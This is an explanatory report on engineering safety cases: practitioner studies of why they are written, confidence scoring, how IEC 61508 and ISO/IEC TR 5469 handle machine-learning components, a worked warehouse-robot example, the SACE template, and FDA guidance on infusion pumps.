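| Being easy to understand and engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

The differences between the top three are too small to mean anything. Nine whole-number ratings cannot average 3.86 or 3.71, but seven can, so two of the nine people probably did not complete the survey. With seven people, 3.86 is a total of 27 points and 3.71 is a total of 26, so one person choosing a 4 instead of a 3 would have made the scores equal.

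The interviews show more clearly than the ratings why people valued these things. One federal assessor told Cheng and colleagues that a safety case lets the agency be more specific about what is wrong with a submission, which makes it easier for the manufacturer to understand what the agency wants. Some of what people call communication is therefore also compliance work that helps the company get its product approved. A safety analyst said that writing down an argument makes people notice their assumptions, and they then have to ask whether they have evidence for them.

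One of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed used an assurance case because the project's extensive safety documentation was hard to navigate. The case gave the team a quick way to organise the documentation and see what each piece of evidence was for.

Thirteen of the 17 companies in the Nordic interviews wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, preferably on the first day of the project. Eleven said that it should come before the safety plan, so that the team could plan its work around the claims and the evidence needed to support them. Five preferred to write the plan first and use the case afterwards to show that they had met each requirement. In practice, though, only three companies developed the case continuously alongside the product.

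The same problem affects the evidence on living safety cases. In Doss and Kelly's 2016 questionnaire, about 90% of 31 practitioners supported regularly re-evaluating the case, but only 6 of the 19 people in the 2024 interviews mentioned a live model as a motive. Diemert and colleagues point out that Doss and Kelly were asking about agile development, in which teams build a product in short cycles and revise it often. Those questions would have prompted respondents to think about re-evaluation.

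### Products that no standard covers

Only two of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed mentioned using safety cases for new systems that have no regulations or guidelines. These two had the most experience with safety cases. One of them, a university researcher who had written many cases for companies, said, "You can't regulate something that doesn't exist." When the idea appeared in the follow-up survey, the group rated it almost as highly as communication. Practitioners seem to find the idea reasonable when someone suggests it, but they do not often bring it up when describing their own work.

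Three of the 19 people interviewed by Diemert and colleagues said that novel or complex systems lacked detailed guidance, so developers had to argue for themselves that the system met its objectives. Three people are too few to show how common this is, and both groups of interviewees came largely from industries with established standards, such as cars, rail and defence. None of the 17 companies in the Nordic study developed AI systems, so that study was also unlikely to find many examples of this.

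Stålhane and Myklebust write that when a customer asks a supplier to comply with IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, both sides have a minimum set of requirements. Without the standard, they would have to write a long list of requirements and agree on all of them. A safety case can present the agreed requirements, but the customer and supplier still have to negotiate them.

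A larger survey shows how many safety practitioners thought existing standards fell short. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019), in *System Safety Practice*, received 124 full or partial responses to an online questionnaire between July and September 2017. They asked how adequate the applicable standards and methods were for ensuring safety in seven fields. The table leaves out the 22 to 36 people per field who answered "do not know".

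| Field | Not adequate | Slightly adequate | Adequate or very adequate | Share in the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications based on AI or machine learning | 48 | 23 | 8 | 90% |
| Self-adaptive systems | 31 | 26 | 11 | 84% |
| Highly automated driving | 30 | 33 | 16 | 80% |
| Distributed networked systems | 31 | 27 | 17 | 77% |
| Drones | 28 | 21 | 18 | 73% |
| Highly automated air traffic control | 10 | 26 | 36 | 50% |
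| Medical and healthcare applications | 7 | 25 | 32 | 50% |

Practitioners were least satisfied in the newest fields, where one would expect regulatory gaps. However, the question covered standards and methods together, so a respondent might have meant poor testing techniques rather than missing rules. Many people probably rated fields they had never worked in. The answers are also nine years old, and standards bodies have since published documents for some of these products, including automated vehicles.

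Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked practitioners about seven obstacles to safety work. Of the 96 people who gave a view on vague standards, 69 said they had a medium or high negative impact. The other six obstacles were all rated worse, including inexperienced safety engineers, which 83 out of 96 rated as having a medium or high negative impact. A safety case would not necessarily help with inexperience, since writing a good one takes experience too.

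*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 about autonomous robots, mainly ones that carry out inspections. Six British bodies gave talks: HSE, ONR, RSSB, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Environment Agency and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Participants then discussed robots for railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and fires. The railway group said the lack of established standards or benchmarks made it harder to get regulatory approval.

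The participants instead expected a safety case from the early stages of design, with a systematic hazard analysis and a comparison of several designs under the ALARP principle. They expected developers to test the robot in simulation and physically, and to show that a human operator could intervene. They also wanted tests showing that the robot's safety system was independent of its AI. The nuclear group suggested limiting the new safety claims to the parts of the robot that are autonomous and using proven technology for the rest.

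Participants still expected developers to follow existing standards wherever they could, which is also HSE's approach to new technology. Even a safety case for a new product might therefore consist largely of showing that the product meets those standards.

Abeywickrama and colleagues report comments from a workshop, not a survey, and give no numbers. They kept the comments anonymous, so readers cannot tell which regulator held which view, or whether a comment in the group discussions came from a regulator. The organisers, from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, are developing reusable templates for assurance cases and had an interest in the subject.

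### How the studies compare

The studies asked different questions of different people, so adding up their numbers would not give a meaningful total.

| Study | Participants | Method | Main result on the use of safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törner and Öhman, 2008 | 10 engineers at 3 Swedish vehicle manufacturers | Interviews | They hoped for help with design, communication and defining acceptable risk |
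| Nair and colleagues, 2012 | 52 practitioners | Online questionnaire | Connecting evidence to standards is important, and judging the evidence is hard |
| Doss and Kelly, 2016 | 31 practitioners | Questionnaire | About 90% supported regular re-evaluation |
| Gleirscher and Nyokabi, survey in 2017 | 124 safety practitioners | Online questionnaire | No question about safety cases; most found standards and methods for AI inadequate |
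| Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | 9 practitioners and researchers | Interviews and ratings | 7 raised communication, 2 raised new systems |
| Almendra and colleagues, 2022 | 31 practitioners and researchers | Online questionnaire | At least 84% cited regulators' or their own organisation's requirements |
| Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023 | 35 experts in 17 companies | Group interviews | 10 companies named compliance, 13 communication |
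| Diemert and colleagues, 2024 | 19 practitioners | Interviews | 12 named compliance, 12 recording the argument |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues, workshop in 2024 | 6 regulatory and assurance bodies, with researchers and industry | Talks and group discussion | Missing standards for robots complicate approval |

Compliance comes up often in studies of people who write safety cases for a living, so it is safe to conclude that it is a common motive. But the studies cannot show what share of safety cases companies write for that reason. Nobody has a list of everyone who works on safety cases, so researchers cannot draw a random sample. Diemert and colleagues emailed 29 people in their professional networks and interviewed 19. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 personal contacts and conference attendees, of whom nine agreed. People who think safety cases are worthwhile may also be more willing to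 be interviewed about them.

Nearly all the participants also had some involvement with safety cases. At least two volunteers for the 2024 interviews had worked on the safety of high-risk systems but not on an assurance case, so they did not qualify. They might have explained how they managed without one. The survey by Gleirscher and Nyokabi did include such people. Only five respondents mentioned GSN or a similar method when asked which safety techniques they knew, though more may have known of assurance cases, which were not among the options. But the survey had no question about safety cases, so it cannot show what these people thought of them.

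The reported benefits are also opinions. Thirteen companies said that safety cases helped communication, but nobody tested whether developers who read one understood the hazards better than those who read an ordinary report. Finding out whether safety cases prevent accidents would also require data on accidents.

### The work of writing and maintaining a case

The Swedish engineers interviewed in 2008 expected a safety case to increase their workload, because it would not replace anything they were already doing. They also worried that suppliers would withhold technical details to protect their intellectual property, and that their own companies lacked people with the right skills. Only five of the 17 companies in the Nordic study said that writing a good safety case takes a long time, but Stålhane and Myklebust report that people often see it as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real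 engineering work". Some teams include every concern anyone has, relevant or not, as a precaution.

Maintenance looks like a more serious problem. Only eight of the 17 companies recorded which parts of the product each part of the safety case depended on. Engineers who replace a braking sensor can use these records to find every claim that relies on tests of the old one, then repeat those tests. Without the records, they have to search the whole case and may miss a claim that no longer holds. This is harder for large systems because their safety cases rest on others written by suppliers, who may change a component without telling the customer.

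Cheng and colleagues found similar concerns. Their participants rated seven challenges, all of which scored above 3 out of 5 for importance. In descending order, they were:

1. finding one's way around a very large case, especially in diagram form
2. updating the case when the software changes
3. finding people with the skill to write a convincing argument
4. dealing with complex and interconnected systems
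5. expressing uncertainty and establishing trust in the argument
6. the method's flexibility, which lets a manufacturer overlook or leave out a hazard
7. incomplete information about requirements and tests

The sixth challenge matters most for products without a standard. The reviewer cannot compare the case with a standard's requirements to notice what is missing, and so depends much more on the manufacturer's own idea of what could go wrong.

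Secrecy makes the skills problem worse, since newcomers have few real examples to learn from. Twelve of the 19 people in the 2024 interviews also complained of inadequate guidance on how to check a case. One blamed the standards, which require companies to write a case but don't cover how to judge whether it is good enough.

### Looking for defeaters

All 19 interviewees relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, but several doubted it was enough. One thought people in the industry trusted peer review too much. Reviewers can spend their time on spelling and notation, and only five interviewees described checking step by step whether each conclusion in an argument followed from the claims supporting it.

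Twelve practitioners had looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, a practice meant to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the aircrew example from the Military Aviation Authority, a writer might cite monthly logbook checks as evidence that aircrew are in recent practice. A colleague looking for defeaters would ask whether the supervisor really reads the logbooks, or whether the hours in them came from flights unlike the planned one. The writer then has to find more evidence, change the argument or admit that the doubt remains.

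One interviewee told Diemert and colleagues about a team that had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team looked for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before. It could fix some immediately, but about 12 had no easy fix.

This is the clearest example in any of these studies of engineers finding a fault through a safety case, but it is one person's recollection of one product, with no details of how serious the problems were. A different kind of thorough review might also have found some of them. The example is as much evidence against ordinary safety cases as it is for defeaters, because the team had written several cases without noticing these problems.

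Practitioners also said that nobody using the method knows when to stop, because there is always another doubt to raise. Established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the components and ask how each could fail, give clearer guidance on when the work is complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a partial remedy by classifying the doubts, or defeaters, in published assurance cases into a checklist for developers and reviewers. The checklist would help a team remember kinds of doubt that others have had, but it cannot show that no new kind exists.

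Practitioners also disagree about whether to keep a defeater in the case once they have answered it. Some think keeping it should increase a reader's confidence because it shows that the team considered the problem. Others fear that a reader unfamiliar with the method will see a list of doubts and criticise the product. The number of answered defeaters is not a reliable measure of a case's quality, because a writer can reword ordinary claims as defeaters and so make the case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

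Stålhane and Myklebust suggest a related exercise, a "negative safety case" that begins with the claim that the system is unsafe if certain things happen. No standard requires one, but they think it would help a company plan maintenance or judge whether it can use a system somewhere new.

### Numerical confidence scores

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. An analyst typically assigns numbers to the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and a formula combines them into a score for the top claim. In the simplest version, the claim that aircrew are competent depends on three independent sub-claims, all of which must be true. If the analyst is 90% confident in each, the result is

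0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

If the analyst is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims, the product is 0.86. A small change in three rough judgements has moved the answer by 13 percentage points. The problem is worse in long arguments, because multiplying many fractions gives a low number even when every step looks sound. Twenty sub-claims at 95% each would give only 0.36. Actual methods use more complex formulas, partly to deal with these effects.

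Of the 19 people in the 2024 interviews, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system, so most of the critics had no such experience. The person with the positive opinion was one of the two, and found it useful to show experts a provisional score and ask them to correct it, because experts find this easier than producing a number from scratch.

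The critics doubted that anyone could turn a judgement about a test report into a reliable number, and thought two analysts might choose very different ones. They also did not know how to use the result, because nobody can say whether a score of 0.82 or 0.87 is enough to release the product. One person imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident the system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove where the figure came from. Some thought that a number without a sound basis was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers in other areas of engineering might rely on it.

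Effort is another obstacle. Diemert and colleagues mention an assurance case with about 500 elements for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One method based on Bayesian probability needs two numbers for each element, or about 1,000 in all. Another, based on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, needs three or four for each, or about 1,500 to 2,000 in all. Somebody would have to choose all these numbers and somebody else review them.

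A 2017 study by Graydon and Holloway, which Diemert and colleagues summarise, independently supports the critics. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples that inventors of such methods had published, but had little success or found that the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service.

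Three of the 17 companies in the Nordic study had started to require a probability for every claim and argument, to show how strongly people believed it. Stålhane and Myklebust do not report whether this changed any decision about a product.

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence in a case, by whatever method, had helped their projects. Eight wanted to make it mandatory and another eight would recommend it. Many of those who did not choose "mandatory" said they would have if the industry had a widely trusted method other than review.

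## The argument for a safety case where no standard applies

Only two of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed mentioned using safety cases to fill a regulatory gap, and the reasoning for doing so is mostly theoretical. It starts from the idea that every safety standard rests on an unstated argument that a product made with the standard's measures will be safe enough. Engineers who follow the standard rely on that argument. When their product doesn't meet the argument's assumptions, they have to make their own case that it is safe enough.

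Most of this literature concerns machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from data instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote.

### How IEC 61508 turns risk into measures

IEC 61508, the general standard from which the car industry's ISO 26262 derives, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises too high. One of its aims is to cover products that have no standard of their own, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which describes the scope of the coming third edition. Such products therefore fall into a regulatory gap only when IEC 61508 does not fit them either.

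Engineers who use the standard first try to remove a hazard by design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. They then add protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to the protective devices.

Engineers find the safety integrity level (SIL) by rating severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, much as carmakers do, and by estimating how often the dangerous situation would arise. A chart called a risk graph converts these estimates into a SIL from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. As Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* shows, the chart can also indicate that the risk needs no special measures or that a single electronic system is not enough.

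Each level sets a limit on failures. The limit takes one form for functions that rarely have to act and another for functions that act often or all the time. The software company itemis gives these ranges:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
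| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in 10 years, and the company can tolerate a rupture once in 5,000 years. The shutdown valve can then fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2.

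The SIL then determines the measures. For hardware, engineers can add up the failure rates of the parts and compare the total with the limit. As in ISO 26262, the numerical limits do not apply to software, whose faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure every time. For software, IEC 61508 has tables of development techniques, such as coding rules, reviews and tests that exercise every branch of the program. Engineers choose among these techniques according to the SIL and have some freedom to combine them.

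Nobody has to show that the techniques for SIL 3 software keep dangerous failures below one in 10 million hours. The tables that list these techniques are based on long experience with conventional programs, and engineers rely on that experience as an unstated argument that the techniques work.

### Why learned software does not fit the tables

An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, examines how far this approach works for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid its use.

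The main difficulty is that a learned program has no specification in the usual sense. A programmer writing software for a light barrier can start from the requirement "stop the machine when something breaks the beam", and a tester can trace that requirement to particular lines of code. For a camera system that detects people, developers collect labelled pictures and let a training procedure adjust the numbers, often millions of them, in a neural network. The goal may be to detect every pedestrian, but no line of code deals with a person in a wheelchair, so a tester who reads the code won't notice if the training pictures include no wheelchairs.

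Testing every branch of the program also loses its value. A neural network typically has few or no branches, because it does the same arithmetic on every picture. A test with one picture can therefore run nearly all the code and still give the tester almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one.

The effects of a repair are also harder to limit. In conventional software, engineers try to keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can check each one. If developers add pictures of people in reflective jackets to a training set, retraining changes the whole network, which may then get worse at detecting people in dark coats. TR 5469 concludes that developers can neither predict the effect of such an addition nor test it separately for each risk.

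Some of the difficulty comes from the task and would exist without machine learning. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares an emergency stop with an evasive manoeuvre. A stop is the same in every situation, but to steer around someone, a robot has to predict where that person will go and what may be hidden behind the next obstacle. Its designers build in many assumptions about the site, often without noticing. The robot can do what they specified and still hit a cyclist in a work yard because they didn't consider cyclists.

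TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing standards cover it. Engineers can develop Class I technology under those standards. For Class II, the standards cover part of the work, and known additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Components of one product can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The gap in the standards may therefore affect only one component of a large machine.

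### The ExamAI proposal

Adler and Klaes worked on ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They considered the most obvious fix, writing new tables of measures for machine learning at each SIL, and found two obstacles. The new measures should be as effective as the old ones at the same level, but the standard doesn't specify how effective the old ones are. The failure limits may also be impossible to meet. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while in 2022 learned models for common classification tasks typically misclassified between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, even with good development practice.

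The first obstacle doesn't go away as models improve. The second depends on the state of technology, and the comparison behind it is slightly inexact, because a robot approaching someone takes many pictures and a mistake on one need not mean that it misses the person.

Their alternative is to drop the tables for learned software and argue, for each product, that the chosen measures are sufficient. They propose a general structure for the argument. The developer begins by showing that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the harm when the model is wrong. After that, "sufficiently safe" breaks down into two claims about each learned model:

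- The developer has reduced the probability of dangerous errors as far as reasonably practicable.
- The probability that remains is below a stated target.

Meeting a target and doing everything practicable are separate tests. A model may beat its target while a cheap improvement is still available, and a developer may miss the target despite having done everything practicable.

Adler and Klaes also divide the work between lawmakers, standards bodies and companies. The law would fix the first few steps of the argument, so that every company had to prove the same high-level claims. Companies would choose how to prove them. As companies gained experience, standards could cover more of the lower levels by describing how to build and check the arguments. Adler and Klaes write in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, that the law should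 stop near the top because a detailed requirement may have no place in a valid argument for a particular product. A rule about camera tests, for example, would only add cost for a robot that works inside a locked cage.

Developers would keep checking the argument after the product went on sale by attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims. If a case assumes that a robot rarely meets children, the robot's operator can count how often it meets them. An American standard for autonomous products, UL 4600, already uses this method.

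The project discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. This tested whether informed people found the idea plausible, but not whether two auditors could use the method on a real machine and agree. Adler and Klaes reported that assurance cases were hardly used in mining, agriculture and manufacturing, the industries they most wanted to reach.

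Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues had made a similar argument three years earlier in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), after work on an experimental self-driving vehicle. They say that developers of such vehicles cannot rely on standards alone because validated ones do not exist, and that driving many test miles is unlikely to be enough by itself. They recommend arguing directly about how the system behaves and using any relevant evidence, including compliance with standards where they exist. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) still described the lack of validated standards as a problem for cars in which AI handles the whole task from camera to steering.

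In the vehicle project, for example, Bloomfield and colleagues outlined an assurance case from the top down and looked for missing evidence. They found that developers of such vehicles try out technologies before anyone has described what the finished vehicle is for, and without that description nobody can work out how far to trust each component. They also analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source program for recognising objects, and found faults in its code, including one kind that could load wrong but plausible numbers into the network.

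The YOLO faults support the argument for safety cases less than they appear to. They were ordinary programming errors, and the researchers found them with static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. IEC 61508 already lists that technique, so a team that had applied that standard to the conventional parts of the software could have found the faults too.

### An invented warehouse robot

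An example with invented numbers shows what a reviewer has to do when no standard applies. A robot carries goods around a warehouse and meets a person 10 times an hour. It has a camera with a learned detector, which misses 1 person in 10,000, and a conventional laser scanner, which misses 1 in 1,000. The robot stops if either detects someone.

Under the ExamAI structure, the company must first justify having a learned detector at all. With the scanner alone, the robot would miss

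10 people per hour × 1/1,000 = 0.01 people per hour,

or one every 100 hours. The company therefore has a good reason to add something. If the two sensors fail independently, the rate at which both miss the same person is

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.000001 per hour,

or once in a million hours. If a double miss counts as a dangerous failure, that is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The sensors may not fail independently, however. Someone crouching behind a stack of pallets is hard for both to detect. Suppose the scanner misses one in ten of the people whom the detector misses. The rate becomes

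10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.0001 per hour,

or once in 10,000 hours. That is 100 times worse, and ten times too often even for SIL 1. Yet each sensor performs exactly as before: the detector still misses 1 person in 10,000 and the scanner 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who checked only the two separate test reports would find nothing wrong.

A company with 50 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have one double miss every five years at the first figure and 20 a year at the second. Not every double miss would injure someone, since people can often step aside, but the company would probably want to know which figure was right.

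Testing can establish the detector's own error rate. If its true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.9999^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 30,000.

If the detector misses one person during the test, the company needs about 47,000 trials instead. The trials must also resemble the robot's real work and be independent, so 30,000 video frames of the same 300 people do not count as 30,000 trials.

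The same method cannot establish the figure of one double miss in a million hours, because that would take about 30 million encounters without a double miss. Those encounters would take 3 million hours of work, or 15 years for all 50 robots. Looking only at the people the detector misses doesn't help much. If the scanner caught the first 29 of them, the company could say with 95% confidence that the scanner misses no more than one in ten of them. Finding those 29 would take about 290,000 encounters, and the result would support only a figure of one double miss in 10,000 hours.

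The company can improve on this by staging difficult situations, such as people crouching or half hidden, instead of waiting for them to occur. But to get from 10,000 hours to a million, it must rely mostly on an argument that the camera and the laser should fail for different reasons. TR 5469 suggests that developers make redundant systems as different as they can, by varying the sensors, training data and teams, and support the claim of independence with analysis and simulation.

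A reviewer of this case would have to question each of its main statements.

| The company's statement | How it could be wrong | What the reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The robot meets 10 people an hour | Someone counted during a quiet shift | Counts from the busiest shift, and a running count once the robot is in use |
| The detector misses 1 in 10,000 | The test included few people who were crouching, carrying boxes or using wheelchairs | Separate results for different postures, clothing and lighting |
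| The test had 30,000 independent trials | Many trials repeat the same encounter | The number of different people, places and days |
| The sensors fail independently | The same obstacle or material defeats both | The scanner's results for people whom the detector missed |
| One double miss in a million hours is safe enough | The company chose the figure because it could reach it | The source of the figure, and who else accepts it |

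The first four rows are questions of fact, unlike the last, so an independent reviewer with enough skill and access to the data can answer them without a standard.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Without a standard there may be no agreed acceptance criterion, and two companies can in good faith reach opposite verdicts on the same robot. TR 5469 mentions several general criteria that a developer might use, including ALARP and GAMAB. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

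Suppose both companies accept that the robot has a double miss once in 10,000 hours. One applies GAMAB, finds that drivers of ordinary warehouse trucks fail to notice someone once in 5,000 hours, and approves the robot as twice as good. The other rejects the robot on the same evidence because it has set itself a target of once in a million hours.

Adler and Klaes take this objection seriously and write that, ideally, different auditors would always reach the same result. They point out that a British framework for reviewing the safety cases of self-driving vehicles defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Numerical confidence scores do not solve the problem either, for the reasons practitioners gave Diemert and colleagues.

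Independent review therefore solves only part of the problem. A reviewer can discover that the company's sensors share a weakness, but has no more authority than the company to choose between GAMAB and a fixed target. Good reviewers are also hard to find. Adler and Klaes consider people with a strong background in both safety engineering and data science extremely rare. If suppliers withhold technical details, a case is harder to challenge. A company that could follow a checklist instead may find it faster and cheaper.

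Setting the top-level claims in law goes further, but how far depends on the wording. If the law says only that a robot must be "sufficiently safe", both companies can claim to comply. If it names the comparison, for example with a human driver, both must argue about that comparison, though they may still measure the driver differently. If it sets a maximum rate of double misses, their verdicts should differ only when their evidence does. But to choose that rate sensibly, lawmakers need much of the experience whose absence left the field without a standard. The UN's rules for automated driving test this division between law and safety case in practice.

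Even under a legal target, the company can also leave out a hazard, because it still chooses the lower-level claims. A template is the usual way to address such omissions.

### SACE, a published template

The University of York publishes a free method called SACE, for the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments. Its current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly changes the part on verification. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

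1. defining where and how the system will operate
2. identifying hazardous scenarios
3. defining what safe operation means in those scenarios
4. setting safety requirements
5. showing that the design meets them
6. managing failures that the design itself may introduce
7. keeping the system safe outside its intended conditions
8. verifying the result

Each stage ends with an argument in GSN, the tree notation, with blanks for the developer to fill in. SACE supplements an ordinary safety process. A companion method, AMLAS, covers the machine-learning components, from the choice of training data to tests on the final hardware. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error.

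The guidance gives examples of omissions. In one, a robot delivers small packages in an office. If its developers list "walls" and "doors" as features of the building, they may overlook that some are made of translucent material, which a laser sensor may fail to detect, so they should specify the material too. In another, the developers of a shuttle bus list "people" when they need to list adults and children separately. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

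SACE also limits how far developers can avoid difficult tests by assuming that difficult cases won't occur. The makers of the warehouse robot, for example, could declare that nobody crouches in the aisles, which would remove the most awkward cases from their tests. Stage 1 requires them to show that the stated conditions are complete and correct, and stage 7 requires a separate argument that the robot stays safe when those conditions do not hold. A reviewer can see immediately whether either argument is missing, but must know warehouses to judge whether the arguments are good.

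The template does not specify how safe the robot must be. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptance criteria as an input and "assume that there exists an acceptable definition of 'sufficiently safe'". They explain that this is hard to define because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, autonomy removes some risks while adding others, and the definition raises ethical questions. They leave these matters to other guidance. KAN's article makes the same point about AMLAS.

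The template also does not settle how much evidence is enough. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024), co-written by several of the people behind SACE, acknowledges that its approach is not precise about this. It finds that other general frameworks for autonomous systems also tend to lack objective criteria that a company could comply with. Two companies using SACE would probably cover the same topics, and a reviewer could compare their cases section by section, but one company might run 30,000 trials and the other 3,000.

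The ExamAI template structures a safety case differently from the AMLAS template, and in 2022 another project was trying to reconcile the two. Its members were still examining whether ExamAI's two claims could serve as general criteria for judging a safety case.

### As standards catch up

The gap in standards for machine learning is narrowing. TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but it recommends deriving acceptance criteria from the properties a system needs and justifying them in an overall argument, for example in an assurance case. In 2022 Adler and Klaes thought the draft was heading towards a rule-based approach, so the published version is closer to their proposal than they expected.

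A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. BSI's reason for it is that existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. Voting on a draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. The draft scope of that edition's first part includes Class I software, and Class II software if the developer also meets the extra requirements in TS 22440. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part keeps a binding annex on how to select techniques, so the tables will probably remain for conventional programs.

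If these documents appear as planned, the makers of the warehouse robot will be able to cite them for some of the work on the detector, such as how they managed the training data, and will have fewer claims to defend from first principles. Adler and Klaes had roughly this handover to standards in mind, but people disagree about whether safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models should turn into fixed standards at all.

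Class III technology is a harder problem. Adler and Klaes say that assurance cases can organise and communicate evidence but cannot generate it. If nobody knows how to show that a component is reliable enough, an honest company has to conclude in its safety case that it has not shown this.

The company may still be able to use the component by redesigning the machine around it. Under TR 5469, existing standards are enough for any class of AI that has no effect on the safety function because other parts of the system keep it separate. A robot with an unpredictable route planner could work in a fenced aisle and lose power whenever someone opens the gate. The safety case would then depend on the fence, the gate switch and the power cut-off, all of which engineers can build to existing standards.

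## Case reports from medical devices, health software and drones

Infusion pumps, health software and drones all came under safety case requirements because existing rules did not prevent harm or did not fit the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for the pump cases, the National Health Service (NHS) in England for the software cases, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) for the drone cases. Some rules already applied to each product. Pump makers, for example, already needed FDA clearance, but many poorly designed pumps had received it.

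### Infusion pumps: why FDA asked for a safety case

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. According to FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events, including deaths, involving external pumps from 2005 through 2009. American healthcare facilities had over two million of these pumps at the time. Companies recalled pumps 87 times in those years. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, FDA's most serious grade, meaning that using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

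One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Other pumps did not make clear whether the patient's weight should be entered in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse enters 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, a weight-based dose comes out 2.2 times too high. Pumps also failed to sound alarms, broke in routine use or caught fire. FDA had mostly dealt with such failures one at a time, but the same problems kept recurring across manufacturers and types of pump.

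Most new pumps reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This gives reviewers an acceptance criterion, but a weak one if the older pumps have design faults too. FDA had published guidance on pump submissions in 1993, but the agency had no way to make companies explain how their designs dealt with the known dangers.

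In draft guidance issued in April 2010, FDA asked companies to include an assurance case with each submission for a new or modified pump. The agency also offered to check companies' software code for errors before they submitted a device, and warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing a pump. It planned to turn the guidance into a regulation that would have required companies to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent, but it did not do so. FDA (2014) announced a final version that still only recommends a safety case, and companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

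### What a pump's safety case contains

In the final guidance, FDA leaves the format of the case to the company but names four hazards that every case should address:

- delivering the right drug at the wrong time, in the wrong amount, or to the wrong patient or part of the body
- giving the wrong drug
- biological or chemical contamination
- physical injury, such as a burn, an electric shock or air in a blood vessel

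The company then looks for causes, starting from FDA's long tables of examples. Several of the tables include a wrongly entered dose, because the cause may be electronic (the circuit that filters out repeated signals from one keystroke fails), mechanical (a key sticks) or human (the user hits the key twice). Better electronics would prevent only the first, so a company might add software that warns about unusually large doses. But FDA's tables also list users ignoring such warnings because they see them too often. The company therefore needs evidence that nurses respond to the warning, as well as a test showing that it appears.

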